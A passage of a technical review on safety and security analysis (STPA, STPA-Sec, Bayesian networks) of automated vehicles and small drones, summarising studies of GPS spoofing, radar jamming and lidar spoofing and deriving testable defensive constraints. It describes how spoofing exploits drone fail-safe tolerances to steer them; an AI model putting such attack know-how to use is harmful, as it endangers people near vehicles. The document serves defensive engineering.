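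Sabaliauskaite and colleagues object that ISO 26262 does not take automation levels into account. The standard does require analysts to rate how well people can control a hazardous event, and that rating can reflect some of the difference between a supervised and a driverless car. But the rating applies to the event as a whole and does not show which countermeasures will still work without a driver. Benyahya and colleagues found a similar gap in security, where existing threat analyses, designed for conventional vehicles, fall short at levels 4 and 5.

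The following year, the same group combined the approach more closely with ISO 26262 and SAE J3061 in *Collaborative Analysis Framework of Safety and Security for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cui, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2019), which includes lidar and GPS among the vehicle's sensors. The group's *AVES* (Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Zhou, 2019) is a framework for automated vehicles at any level of automation and connectivity. It uses tables to relate requirements, countermeasures and components, an idea from Quality Function Deployment, a technique for turning customers' wishes into design decisions. Such tables help an engineer see which countermeasures serve several requirements at once, but they do not show how likely the attacks are.

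### Turning loss scenarios into probabilities

Liu and colleagues tried to add that missing estimate for connected automated vehicles. They started from STPA-SafeSec, a method by Friedberg and colleagues that merges STPA with STPA-Sec. Liew and colleagues explain that STPA-SafeSec supplements the control structure with a diagram of physical components, such as network devices and connections. The analyst marks which safety and security constraints an attack on each component could violate, then prioritizes components for detailed security analysis by the number of those constraints and how critical they are.

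A GPS receiver would rank high by this measure, because a false position can make the vehicle break constraints on lane keeping, speed and permitted areas. A road sign or a pedestrian's coat would appear in the ranking only if the analyst treated it as a component.

According to Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, Liu and colleagues added the STRIDE threat categories and a Bayesian network to STPA-SafeSec. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022), a study of ships, identified 17 unsafe control actions with STPA-Sec. It noted that the results of STRIDE could be a useful addition because STPA-Sec has no threat model of its own for suggesting new causes.

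STRIDE only partly covers attacks on sensors. GPS spoofing fits its spoofing category because the attacker imitates a satellite, and jamming fits denial of service. An adversarial patch on a lorry imitates no one and leaves the car's data and software untouched, so an analyst has to stretch the tampering category to include changes to the lorry.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each arrow runs from one event to another that it makes more or less likely. An analyst generally converts a loss scenario into a network by making each condition a node and giving each node a table of its probabilities under every combination of its causes. The analyst can then use the network to calculate how likely the loss is, or how likely each cause is given that the loss has occurred.

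In an invented example, a car faces GPS spoofing on 1 trip in 1,000. Its position check fails to reject the false position 20 per cent of the time, and the car then leaves the road 30 per cent of the time. The probability for one trip is

0.001 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00006

or 6 in 100,000. Suppose ordinary GPS errors occur on 1 trip in 100, the check misses 2 per cent of them, and the car again leaves the road 30 per cent of the time. That adds another 6 in 100,000. A better check that misses only 5 per cent of spoofed positions would cut the total from 12 to 7.5 in 100,000, a reduction of more than a third.

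If the estimate of 1 spoofed trip in 1,000 were a hundred times too high, the same improvement would reduce the total by less than 1 per cent. The probability that spoofing was the cause when a car leaves the road would also fall, from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

Experiments can supply some of these figures, such as how often a check rejects a false position, but not how often someone will attack. Public databases of known software flaws don't provide attack rates either, and a receiver that accepts a convincing false signal may have no flaw of the kind they record. Liew and colleagues criticised STPA-SafeSec for leaving unclear how it defines threats and the likelihood of exploiting them. A Bayesian network requires the analyst to write those likelihoods down, so a reviewer can at least change them and see whether the ranking of defences changes.

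In the example, halving the share of spoofed positions that the check misses halves the risk from spoofing, regardless of the attack rate. A network is therefore much better suited to comparing defences against the same attack than to estimating the car's total risk or deciding whether to spend money on protection against attacks or against ordinary faults.

Bayesian networks also cannot represent feedback directly, because their arrows may not form a loop and a control structure consists of loops. *Reliability assessment of autonomous vehicles based on the safety control structure* converts a STAMP control structure for a level 5 car into a diagram without loops before building a network on it. Removing the loops matters little for a single missed pedestrian, but it matters for GPS spoofing, where the false position changes the steering, the steering changes where the car is, and the next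 reading depends on both. An analyst can represent this feedback by repeating the nodes for each time step, but the network grows quickly.

Li and colleagues also object that existing combined methods, including that of Liu and colleagues, mostly place safety and security side by side without modelling how one affects the other. Qi Liu co-authored both papers, so this is partly self-criticism. The objection applies more to how analysts have built Bayesian networks than to Bayesian networks in general, since an arrow can run from an attack to a failure. Li and colleagues themselves credit an earlier network, for chemical plants, with at least some coupling between safety and security.

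Their alternative, which does not use STPA, combines two probabilities with a copula. This is a function C that links the separate probabilities u and v of two events to the probability that both happen, C(u, v). If the events are independent, C(u, v) = u × v, so two events with a probability of 10 per cent each coincide 1 per cent of the time. One of the copulas they use, the Frank copula, has a parameter θ for the strength of the dependence:

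C(u, v) = −(1/θ) ln[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)]

With θ = 5, the same two events coincide about 3.4 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues model hardware that wears out and attackers who inject data at an increasing rate. They prove that the probability of joint failure rises with the dependence, and they use simulations to examine how the timing of a security update affects that probability.

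The idea suits sensor attacks, though Li and colleagues don't apply it to them. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from a camera may wait for fog to weaken the lidar, so multiplying the two probabilities would understate the danger. But someone still has to choose θ, and the defence they study, a software update, will not stop a roadside transmitter.

Some newer work avoids the question of probability. Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu (2025), in *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS*, combine STPA-Sec and STRIDE with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a model of a system. They want to show that safety properties still hold when an attacker has compromised part of the system, and to generate parts of the written safety argument from the result. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, from Liu's group, ranks risks with a matrix instead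 of a network, though it covers AEB, not a whole vehicle. A proof doesn't measure how often an attack will happen, but an engineer who needs a constraint on the car may not need that information.

### People who rely on the truck having stopped

An AEB analysis examines whether the vehicle brakes for a person in its path and does not need to explain why the person is there. On a mine site, a mechanic may walk up to a truck because a display shows it standing still, or a shovel operator may swing a loaded bucket over the place where the truck should be. If spoofing has corrupted the reported position, the person acts on a wrong process model and enters danger even though the truck's emergency brake works correctly.

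The site-wide hazards in the York analysis cover this case, since they include people getting squeezed close to a machine and a machine that people cannot adequately slow, stop and immobilise. To use these hazards for security, an analyst would add the mechanic to the control structure as a controller, with "approach the truck" as a control action and the display as feedback. The unsafe control action is approaching while the truck can still move. The resulting constraint is that nobody may approach until something independent of the reported position, such as a lock on the brakes, confirms that the truck cannot move. An analysis of a single function would be unlikely to produce this constraint.

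In their taxi study, Lee and Madnick list 48 requirements from their STPA-based method and 23 from CHASSIS, the alternative technique.

| Subject of the requirements | STPA-based method | CHASSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 7 | 2 |
| Organisation and operations | 14 | 7 |
| Design of the vehicle | 13 | 10 |
| The fleet's computer infrastructure | 14 | 4 |

Only three of the 25 additional requirements concern the design of the vehicle. The count doesn't measure their quality, and the study was about software updates, so a sensor study could turn out differently. Still, the other analyses here are similar. They add people, servers and procedures but omit the details of what false readings an attacker can make a lidar or GPS receiver produce.

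Lee and Madnick found that the number of scenarios grew quickly even within a fairly narrow boundary, so they too recommend starting with an abstract control structure. For a haul truck, a first round of analysis covering the whole site would identify the mechanic and the shovel operator as people who depend on the truck's position. The next round could model the component that produces that position in more detail, down to the satellite signals.

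## Small drones under GPS spoofing

A small drone usually has fewer ways than a haul truck to check its position. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) rely on GPS alone to follow a route, stay inside a permitted area and return home. Three teams have analysed small drones with STPA-Sec or plain STPA, but the clearest evidence of how a false position affects a small drone comes from experiments by researchers who used neither method.

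### A stable drone in the wrong place

A drone's control structure has at least three levels. A pilot or mission planner chooses a route, the autopilot turns the route into motor commands, and the airframe moves. The autopilot and the pilot receive the drone's position, height and battery level as feedback.

The autopilot runs two control loops. The inner loop uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to keep the drone level and can work without GPS. The outer loop compares the drone's estimated position with its target position and tilts the drone to close the gap. GPS spoofing acts mainly on the outer loop, so a spoofed drone can fly smoothly in the wrong place with nothing wrong on the pilot's display.

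Several other functions use the same position. In the following illustration, the GPS receiver reports a position 50 metres east of the true one.

| Function | How it uses the position | Result of the 50-metre error |
|---|---|---|
| Following a route | Steers towards the next point on the route | The drone flies 50 metres too far west |
| Geofence (a boundary that the software enforces) | Compares the position with a stored boundary | The drone can cross the western boundary by 50 metres |
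| Return to home | Flies to the stored coordinates of the take-off point | The drone lands 50 metres west of it |
| Position report | Sends the position to the pilot | The display shows the drone on its route |

Like the haul truck's permitted-area safeguard, the geofence and the return-to-home function fail when the position is wrong. A geofence can also cause harm, because a drone whose spoofed position is inside a no-fly zone may land wherever it actually is. Huang and Yang demonstrated this on a DJI drone in 2015.

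A drone that loses GPS to jamming switches to a fail-safe mode, a preset response such as hovering, landing or returning home. Sharifi and colleagues point out that returning home requires GPS.

### Requirements for a drone that did not exist yet

*A STPA-Sec Case Study* (Sayers, Feighery and Span, 2020) applies STPA-Sec to a notional small drone. Two systems engineering cadets at the United States Air Force Academy did the work in a semester of independent study, with help from their instructor and from drone operators and other specialists in working-group sessions.

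The analysis uses a drone that was still a concept, because designers have the most options at that stage. The aim is to avoid examining finished components and adding protection once the system is in use. The argument for starting early is especially strong for GPS, because a second way of measuring position needs a sensor, computing power and battery capacity, and a small drone has little room for any of them after the design is fixed.

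The case study develops security requirements at three levels: functional requirements, engineering considerations for the design, and specification criteria for the architecture. Slides from INCOSE (2021), the professional body for systems engineers, draw on earlier work by Span and show a similar division into conceptual, architectural and design analysis. The abstract by Sayers and colleagues describes the three levels but does not mention GPS or the camera, so the examples in this table are illustrative.

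| Level | GPS | Camera used for landing |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirement | The drone must stay inside its permitted area even if its GPS position is false | The drone must not land on a person even if the camera misses them |
| Design consideration | Which other measurement could reveal a false position, and how soon? | What can detect a person when glare blinds the camera? |
| Architectural criterion | The geofence must receive a position estimate that does not come from GPS | The landing controller must receive data from a second type of sensor |

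The architectural row is the one a manufacturer can implement and an inspector can check, and the functional row gives the reason for it. If somebody later proposes removing the second sensor to save 40 grams, the team can trace the sensor back to the hazard it guards against.

Sayers and colleagues conclude that their approach produces traceable requirements that engineers can verify "with confidence". That plausibly describes how the requirements are written. But the drone in the case study is notional and could not be flight-tested, so the study is not evidence that a drone built to those requirements would withstand spoofing.

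### What the commanders wanted to protect

Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues in Virginia analysed a reconnaissance drone in more detail. Their paper *MISSION AWARE* (2017) combines STPA-Sec with a search for known vulnerabilities. A companion paper from the same year, *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* by Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, explains how they gathered the information for the analysis.

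Carter and colleagues report that they began with a structured discussion, which they call the War Room, among two commanders who plan such missions, two designers of the drone and an analyst. The analyst asked about goals and unacceptable outcomes, then posed hypothetical problems, such as what an operator would do if the drone lost some function in flight.

The commanders defined success as a clear, continuous video of the area, whatever the video showed. Failure meant not detecting a real threat there. They cared little about losing the drone, provided it had already sent its pictures, because it was small and held little sensitive information. This led to an unusual order of losses:

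- L1: people or equipment lost because information was wrong or missing
- L2: loss of sensitive technology or knowledge
- L3: valuable equipment, personnel or civilians lost because the drone went out of control

The hazards were missing information (H1), wrong information (H2) and loss of control in an unacceptable area (H3). An analyst who considered only crashes and injuries caused by the drone would have missed the loss that mattered most to the commanders.

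The published unsafe control actions concern the commands to move a control surface, take a picture and send data. Moving a control surface is unsafe, for example, if it takes the drone into an area it should avoid. The matching constraint allows control surfaces to move only on authentic commands from the flight control system. This would stop an intruder who sends forged commands, but it doesn't protect against GPS spoofing, because the flight control system computes a wrong course from the false position and sends authentic commands to follow it.

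GPS also mattered to this mission because a picture of an enemy vehicle is of little use unless commanders know where it was taken. If the position is false, the drone can send a genuine picture with the wrong coordinates, and troops may prepare for a threat in the wrong place. In this scenario, hazard H2 leads to loss L1, the top priority.

The GPS paths that Bakirtzis and colleagues publish run only through flight control to hazard H3, and from there to losses L2 and L3. They omit the path through the picture's coordinates, probably because those coordinates do not steer anything. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) reports the same kind of gap in a study of an autonomous boat. STPA-Sec concentrates on control loops, so it can overlook data that plays no direct part in control. Adding a diagram of all the boat's data flows revealed five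 more threats, mostly involving missing encryption. On the reconnaissance drone, such a diagram would include an arrow from the GPS receiver to the image file.

### A search that found Android flaws

Bakirtzis and colleagues turned their model of the drone into a graph to connect hazards with real vulnerabilities. Each component is a node, each communication link is an arrow, and both are labelled with details such as the product name or the protocol. A program compares these labels with three public databases: CVE (flaws in particular products), CWE (general types of weakness) and CAPEC (patterns of attack). Analysts discard the matches that do not apply and trace the rest from the component to the constraint it could break, and then to the resulting hazard and loss.

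Denial of service had also been identified in the discussion as the most likely kind of attack, since an enemy would have little time to prepare anything elaborate against a short mission. Together, these steps narrowed the focus to three subsystems.

| Subsystem | What the database search found | Effect on the drone | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | Two flaws in the Android operating system | An attacker could compromise the receiver and then the main flight processor | L2, L3 |
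| XBee radio | Two bugs in radio software | Malformed messages could crash it and cut communication | L1, L2, L3 |
| GoPro camera | Two flaws in its start and restart commands | An attacker could run code on the camera or stop it | L1 |

Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that the two GPS flaws affect Android, but argue that someone could configure the drone in a way that exposes it to them. At an early stage, they prefer to keep doubtful matches and report them to the mission's planners. That is defensible for a first list, but neither flaw involves the signals that the receiver picks up.

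The omission follows from the method's definitions, under which an attack path exists only where a database entry matches a node or an arrow. A spoofable receiver may have no such entry, because the weakness is in the civilian GPS signal, which carries no proof of its origin. Sharifi and colleagues add that attacks on small drones rarely appear in these databases and call for a separate database.

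The result could mislead a team. If the developers patched both Android flaws, or confirmed that the drone did not run Android, the published search would show no remaining flaws in the GPS receiver, even though the drone would be as easy to spoof as before.

The match that Bakirtzis and colleagues report from CAPEC concerns executable files. A better search might find counterfeit signals, since a catalogue of attack patterns can describe them in general terms. An analyst could make spoofing easier to find by drawing the satellite signal as an arrow into the drone and describing it as "radio signal, not authenticated", instead of describing only the receiver's hardware and software. Letting the analyst attach a threat by hand when a hazard has no match would also help. The STPA-Sec half of the study had already established that the drone must not enter certain areas, which is enough reason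 to ask what a false position would do.

The camera results have the same limitation. They cover ways to take over or stop the camera, but not a bright light or a decoy in front of it. A decoy vehicle might be the more serious threat for this mission, because the camera would send clear, continuous video of something that was not real.

### What 19 drones offered their pilots

In *Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations*, Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou used plain STPA in 2017, without considering attackers, to find out how much safety manufacturers were building into drones already on sale. They modeled a generic rotor drone with a remote control and a display. Their losses are injury and property damage but not failed missions, which Bakirtzis and colleagues include.

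The analysis identified 20 unsafe control actions, 31 causes and 70 safety requirements. All the unsafe control actions are the pilot's, such as not slowing the drone as it approaches the edge of its permitted area. Eight of the 20 concern the limits of that area, and four of those involve horizontal limits, where a false GPS position would mislead the pilot most directly.

Their list of causes includes radio interference, poor visibility of the display and flat batteries. It does not include a working radio link that delivers a false position. Some of the requirements would still help against spoofing, although others would fail along with GPS:

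- The display must show the drone's position and its closeness to the limits, and a warning must sound when it reaches them. If these functions rely on GPS, they repeat the false position.
- The pilot must keep the drone in sight. This gives the pilot evidence that an attacker cannot change through GPS, though a slow drift is hard to judge from a distance.
- Somebody must land the drone if it moves without a command. This could end an attack on a hovering drone, as long as the ground below is clear.

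The last two depend on a pilot who is watching. They offer little protection to a delivery drone several kilometres away.

Plioutsias and colleagues then compared the requirements with the manuals of 19 popular drones. The best model met 79 per cent of the requirements that involve the drone's automation, the worst met 21 per cent, and the median was 50 per cent. More expensive drones tended to meet more of these requirements, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for April 2016 prices and 0.59 for May 2017 prices.

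These figures are weak evidence of resistance to spoofing. The article reports only the share of requirements each drone met, so a reader cannot tell which models warned the pilot at the boundary. Many of the 70 requirements also cover matters such as batteries, maintenance and the language of the manual, so a drone could meet most of them and still follow a false position without any warning.

Manuals are a poor guide to what a drone does without GPS. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, found that the manuals of three popular models explained what happens when the remote control signal is lost but did not mention a fail-safe for loss of GPS, so the researchers had to discover it by experiment.

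### What happens when the signal comes back

Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) wanted a way to lead hostile drones out of protected areas. In *Tractor Beam*, they studied how four consumer drones on automatic routes respond to losing GPS and to regaining a signal, even a false one. They had government permission for their tests.

| Drone | After losing GPS | After a GPS signal returns |
|---|---|---|
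| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers, using its barometer to hold its height | Hovers using GPS |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovers, using optical sensors | Hovers using GPS |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers | Resumes its route |
| 3DR Solo | Holds its height with its barometer | Stays in fail-safe mode until the pilot changes it |

All four designs are reasonable if the only danger is a brief loss of signal between tall buildings. In that case, resuming the route seems the most useful response, because the drone finishes its job without help. Under spoofing, resuming the route is the worst response and ignoring the GPS signal is the best. The Bebop 2 went back to its route using the false position, and the two DJI drones used it to hold their place. The Solo ignored the false signal once it had entered its fail-safe mode.

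The Solo was still vulnerable to spoofing, because it keeps relying on GPS if the attack doesn't trigger its fail-safe mode. Every tenth of a second, its software compares the GPS speed with the speed predicted from its inertial sensors. It switches to fail-safe mode only after the disagreements add up to at least a second. In field experiments and simulations, Noh and colleagues steered all four models in directions they chose, with errors of less than 20 degrees for the Phantom 3 and no more than 10 degrees for the others.

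The one-second tolerance keeps the drone from reacting to brief errors that occur without an attacker, such as those caused by signals reflecting off buildings. A 20-minute flight includes 12,000 of these checks. If one in a thousand failed by chance, a drone that reacted to every failure would interrupt its flight about 12 times. Noh and colleagues expect other manufacturers to need some tolerance for the same reason.

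Four models from the 2010s cannot represent the drones on sale today, and manufacturers may have changed their software since. But in 2026 Sharifi and colleagues still described most commercial drones as relying on rigid fail-safe responses, mainly hovering or returning home.

### From the experiments to a loss scenario

Noh and colleagues did not use STPA, but their results fit into it easily. The following scenario is an inference from the behaviour of the Bebop 2. A survey drone is following a route beside a motorway, out of its pilot's sight. It loses GPS and correctly hovers. A false signal then places it farther from the motorway than it really is. The autopilot accepts the false position and resumes the route, which steers the drone towards the traffic. The geofence does not intervene, because it uses the same position. The drone's battery runs low and it lands on the carriageway.

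The autopilot's unsafe control action is to steer towards the motorway when the drone is already at the edge of its permitted area. The causes are the false position and the rule that the emergency ends when any signal returns.

A manufacturer can change that rule. A suitable constraint is that the drone must not resume GPS-guided flight after an outage until a source other than GPS confirms its position. It would also help when an ordinary reflection produces a bad position just after an outage.

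For the two DJI drones, the unsafe control action differs slightly in that the autopilot moves the drone when it should stay in place. The false position makes it look as if wind is pushing the drone away, so the autopilot compensates for a movement that never happened.

The Solo also needs a scenario, even though its fail-safe mode resists false signals best. The drone hovers until the pilot chooses a new mode, which is safe only temporarily. If the pilot cannot see the drone or does not respond, nobody lands it before the battery runs out, which is an unsafe control action of the "not given" type.

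### The defences available in 2026

Requiring confirmation after an outage does not help against spoofing that causes no outage. Sharifi and colleagues distinguish coarse spoofing, which causes sudden jumps in position or a loss of signal, from stealthy spoofing, which gradually shifts the reported position. They say stealthy spoofing can lead to gradual deviation from the route, a faulty return home and entry into prohibited airspace.

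The cheapest defence monitors the signal for anomalies such as an abrupt change in strength. It suits small drones because it needs almost no extra equipment, but it works mainly against coarse attacks. Cryptographic authentication would let the receiver check that a signal is genuine with little computation, but only if the satellite signals carry the authentication and the receiver supports it. According to Sharifi and colleagues, such signals remain largely unavailable to civilian operators.

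Machine learning can look for subtler patterns than a fixed threshold can, but it needs examples of many different attacks, and these are scarce. It also needs computing power that a small drone may not have, and it is hard to validate in real flight conditions.

Sharifi and colleagues rate comparing GPS with other sensors as useful against both coarse and sophisticated spoofing attacks. Inertial sensors can estimate the drone's movement without an outside signal, but their errors accumulate. A camera can track features on the ground if there is enough light and visible texture, so it works better over a car park than over a lake. Many low-cost drones lack the sensors for a thorough comparison and rely on simple signal checks, which a stealthy attack can pass. Even well-equipped drones are vulnerable, because an attacker who also disturbs the inertial sensors may be able to make their readings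 agree with the false GPS position.

Noh and colleagues doubted that small drones could carry enough equipment to suppress false signals, and proposed moving part of the defence to the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA are developing a traffic management system for drones. As Noh and colleagues describe it, each drone registers its route before flight, and the system tracks the drone and takes control if it leaves that route. Receivers at fixed ground stations could also detect false GPS signals nearby, because each station's location is already known.

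As on the mine site, however, the tracking must not depend on the vehicle's own GPS. American rules require drones to broadcast their identity and position, and Sharifi and colleagues expect the traffic system to collect these broadcasts. The system would need radar or another independent measurement to detect a spoofed drone.

### Sixty seconds to the geofence

A constraint that requires an independent position check also has to state how often the drone makes it. In an invented example, a drone flies along a route 30 metres inside its geofence, and stealthy spoofing makes it drift towards the boundary at 0.5 metres per second. If nothing detects the drift, the drone reaches the boundary after

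30 / 0.5 = 60 seconds

One check every 60 seconds is not enough, because the drone might check just before the drift begins and not again until it reaches the boundary. Detection and recovery also take time. The independent estimate has its own error, so the drone cannot treat a small difference as an attack, and it needs more than one failed check to avoid false alarms. Once it has detected the problem, it needs time to stop drifting.

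Let M be the margin in metres, v the speed of the drift, e the smallest position error that the check can detect, r the response time in seconds and n the number of failed checks in a row that the drone requires. The longest acceptable interval between checks is then

interval = [(M − e) / v − r] / n

Suppose the check can detect an error of 10 metres, the response takes 10 seconds and the drone requires three failed checks. The interval is

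[(30 − 10) / 0.5 − 10] / 3 = 10 seconds

In the worst case, the error reaches 10 metres after 20 seconds, just after a check has passed. The next three checks fail at 30, 40 and 50 seconds, and the drone stops at 60 seconds, exactly on the boundary. A real design would need a shorter interval between checks to leave a margin.

The accuracy of the check matters at least as much as its frequency. If the check can detect only errors of 25 metres or more, the drift takes 50 seconds to become detectable and the response takes the remaining 10, so no interval between checks is short enough.

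This rules out some sensors that might seem suitable. If a cheap accelerometer has a constant error of 0.02 metres per second squared, the position calculated from it alone is wrong by ½ × 0.02 × 60² = 36 metres after a minute, which is more than the whole margin. The drone needs a reference whose error does not keep growing, such as a camera that recognises landmarks on a stored map.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker causes a drift of 0.5 metres per second, but the attacker may choose a faster one. A speed check like the Solo's can limit how fast the position can drift unnoticed, though it might pass all 600 times it runs in the 60 seconds if a difference of 0.5 metres per second is within its tolerance. Suppose it reliably catches only drifts faster than 2 metres per second. At that speed the drone reaches the boundary in 15 seconds. The error takes 5 seconds to become detectable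 and the response takes another 10, so even continuous position checks would be too late. With one check per second, the margin would have to grow to 10 + 2 × (3 + 10) = 36 metres.

For the original case, the constraint could read: "The drone must compare its GPS position at least every 10 seconds with an estimate that does not depend on GPS, and after three successive differences of more than 10 metres it must stop drifting within 10 seconds." An engineer can test each of these numbers. The Phantom 3's fail-safe mode might not pass on a windy day, because it uses a barometer to hold the drone's height but cannot stop the wind from carrying it sideways. The Phantom 4 would be more likely to pass, at least over ground its optical sensors can track.

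## Writing security constraints from the loss scenarios

An engineer can test the geofence constraint for the spoofed drone because it specifies what must act, under what condition, in what way and how soon. Published constraints often leave one of these out. In the reconnaissance drone analysis in *Mission Aware Cyber-physical Security* (Bakirtzis et al., 2017), one constraint requires components to send data and feedback to the appropriate monitors "at regular intervals" but doesn't set the interval, so a drone that reported its position once an hour would comply.

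The templates in *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020), one for each type of unsafe control action, make such gaps easier to notice. The right-hand column shows them applied to AEB with invented numbers.

| Type of unsafe control action | Template | Example for AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller must give the command when D | AEB must brake when a pedestrian is in the path and within stopping distance |
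| Given | The controller must not give the command when E | AEB must not brake hard when the path is clear |
| Given too early or too late | The controller must give the command within F seconds of G | AEB must brake within 0.2 seconds of a pedestrian coming within 5.4 metres |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The controller must stop giving the command within H seconds of J | AEB must release the brakes within 1 second of the path clearing |

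The last template covers only commands held too long. Sharma and colleagues describe one such case, where late feedback keeps the brakes on after the danger has passed and the car stops unnecessarily. Leveson and Thomas address a command stopped too soon with the constraint that the controller must not stop braking before the vehicle has slowed to a given speed.

When a constraint needs a number that nobody knows yet, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" in its place, as in a requirement that an aircraft start to decelerate within "TBD seconds" of landing. This is better than a vague phrase such as "regular intervals", because a reviewer can search the document for "TBD" and ask for the figure.

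### Replacing "use robust sensors"

A security constraint is testable only if it specifies which attack the sensor must withstand and what the car must still be able to do during that attack. For the scenario in which jamming raises the radar's noise level and hides a pedestrian, "use robust sensors" specifies neither, so no car could fail a test of it. Ghosh's dissertation proposes remedies of this kind, a "robust algorithm" in the STPA-Sec half and a "robust AI/ML framework" in the other half.

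It also runs into a warning from Leveson and Thomas, who advise against naming a solution early because the team may then overlook a better one. "Use robust sensors" names a solution without stating what the solution has to achieve. A checkable version could read:

"If the radar's noise level stays above its normal range for 0.2 seconds, the braking controller must, within the next 0.5 seconds, begin slowing the car to a speed at which it can stop within the distance the camera shows to be clear."

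An engineer can test this constraint against simulated jammers of different strengths and record when the car starts to slow. The engineer still needs a number for "normal range", which could come from recordings in ordinary traffic, where other cars' radars also add noise. Constraints can become more detailed as the project proceeds. In Sayers and colleagues' scheme for a notional drone, a functional requirement can leave the choice of sensor open, and the architectural criteria can settle it later.

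The condition has to be something the car can detect, such as the noise level in the jamming example. "When an attacker is hiding a pedestrian" can't be the condition, even though it describes the danger exactly, because the car has no way of knowing it. The tester knows where the pedestrian is, and should use that true position to judge whether the car reacted well enough.

An adversarial patch may leave no sign in the camera data, so the analyst has to find another condition to trigger the constraint, such as a radar echo where the camera shows an empty road. If there is none, the constraint can apply all the time, like a low speed limit beside parked cars.

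Shimizu and colleagues note that engineers can check a constraint by testing or by formal proof. A proof covers every possible state of a model, but the number of states can explode as the system grows more complex, so they suggest proving the safety-critical part and testing the whole system. The jamming constraint can be split this way. A proof could show that the software always slows the car after registering high noise, but engineers would need tests with a radar to confirm that jamming registers as high noise.

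### Preventing false data, detecting it and limiting the harm

A constraint can keep false data out of the controller, make the controller detect conflicts in its data, or limit what happens when the controller can no longer rely on that data. In the table, "derived" marks constraints and countermeasures from published STPA or STPA-Sec analyses, and "inferred" marks illustrations based on the attacks and loss scenarios.

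| Purpose | Constraint | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent false data | The drone must collect data only on an authentic command from its operator | Derived in *Mission Aware Cyber-physical Security* |
| Prevent false data | The lidar must vary its timing so that an outsider cannot predict it | Inferred |
| Detect disagreement between sources | If the camera and a radio message give different traffic-light colours, the car must alert the driver or enter a safe state | Derived in *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* |
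| Detect physically implausible data | The tracking software must flag a pedestrian who seems to move faster than 13 metres per second | Inferred |
| Detect inconsistency over time | The tracking software must flag an object that vanishes from open road between two readings | Inferred |
| Limit harm by slowing down | The car must slow down when it cannot confirm that its forward sensor has a working view | Inferred |
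| Limit harm by stopping | AEB must brake with the required force once an object is inside the collision imminent braking distance | Derived by Sharma and colleagues |
| Limit harm by landing | If nothing confirms the drone's position within 60 seconds of a GPS outage, the drone must land where its camera shows clear ground | Inferred |
| Limit harm by handing over | When the monitors detect a risk that the driver can handle, the car must ask the driver to take over | Derived by Kou and colleagues, reworded |

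One advantage of prevention is that the controller never has to choose between conflicting readings. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, researchers who attacked nine popular lidars found that newer models with randomised timing effectively deterred the injection of fake objects. An attacker who cannot predict when the lidar will accept an echo has trouble placing a false one at a chosen distance. Randomised timing should help less against blinding, which does not need exact timing. Cameras may have no comparable defence, since they cannot exclude the light from a printed pattern.

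Plausibility checks require few resources but catch only careless attacks. A phantom pedestrian moving at a normal walking pace passes the speed check in the table. A real pedestrian may also disappear between two readings by stepping behind a van, so the software has to account for which parts of the road are within its sensors' range and line of sight.

Constraints that limit harm can work even if nobody foresaw the method of attack. They apply to human controllers too, as with the shovel operator's stop command that Sidhu analysed. But something must trigger them, and each has its own drawback. For example, an attacker who can make a car slow down can hold up traffic. Engineers also have little evidence for setting the numbers in these constraints. Chen and colleagues found that earlier studies of attacks on driver-assistance systems had largely overlooked driver intervention and built-in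 safety functions such as emergency braking.

### Acting on one sensor or waiting for agreement

If the radar reports a pedestrian and the camera shows an empty road, an attacker may be hiding a real pedestrian from the camera or creating a phantom in the radar. The controller can't determine which from the disagreement alone, so the designer has to decide in advance which error the car should risk.

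With two or three sensors, the possible rules are:

| Sensors | The car brakes when | Sensors to deceive to hide a real object | Sensors to deceive to create a phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either one reports an object | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Both report it | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Any one reports it | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | At least two report it | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | All three report it | 1 | 3 |

If the car brakes when at least k of its n sensors report an object, an attacker has to deceive k sensors to create a phantom object and n − k + 1 to hide a real one. These two numbers add up to n + 1. With two sensors the total is 3, so one of the attacks needs only one sensor, whichever k the designer picks. With three sensors the total is 4, so the designer can make both attacks require two. Making both require three takes five sensors.

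This arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes that all the sensors cover the same stretch of road, that an attacker has to deceive each one separately, and that every sensor is working. A single object can escape both camera and lidar, and researchers have defeated fusion systems in experiments. Sensors can also drop out. Suppose a car follows the two-out-of-three rule and fog leaves its lidar with no useful data. If the software counts the lidar as reporting no object, the attacker only has to deceive one of the other two sensors to hide a pedestrian. If the software ignores the lidar, the car has two sensors left and the designer has to choose between the two-sensor rules. The constraint should therefore state what happens to the vote when a sensor drops out.

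The choice also depends on the driving situation. On a quiet street at 25 km/h, with nobody behind, braking for a phantom obstacle does little damage, so acting on one sensor is reasonable. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, the same rule could let an attacker cause a serious crash with one false reading. A car with a rear sensor could switch rules depending on the traffic behind it, but attackers would then have a reason to target that sensor too.

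A designer can reduce the conflict by setting different rules for different commands. Sharma and colleagues divide the approach to an obstacle into stages, with a warning distance, a range for normal braking, and the collision imminent braking distance. An analyst could let one sensor trigger gentle braking in the outer stages and require two for full braking. This works well for an object visible from far away, but it helps less with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, because the vehicle has no outer stages in which to slow down.

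### What confirmation costs at 25 km/h

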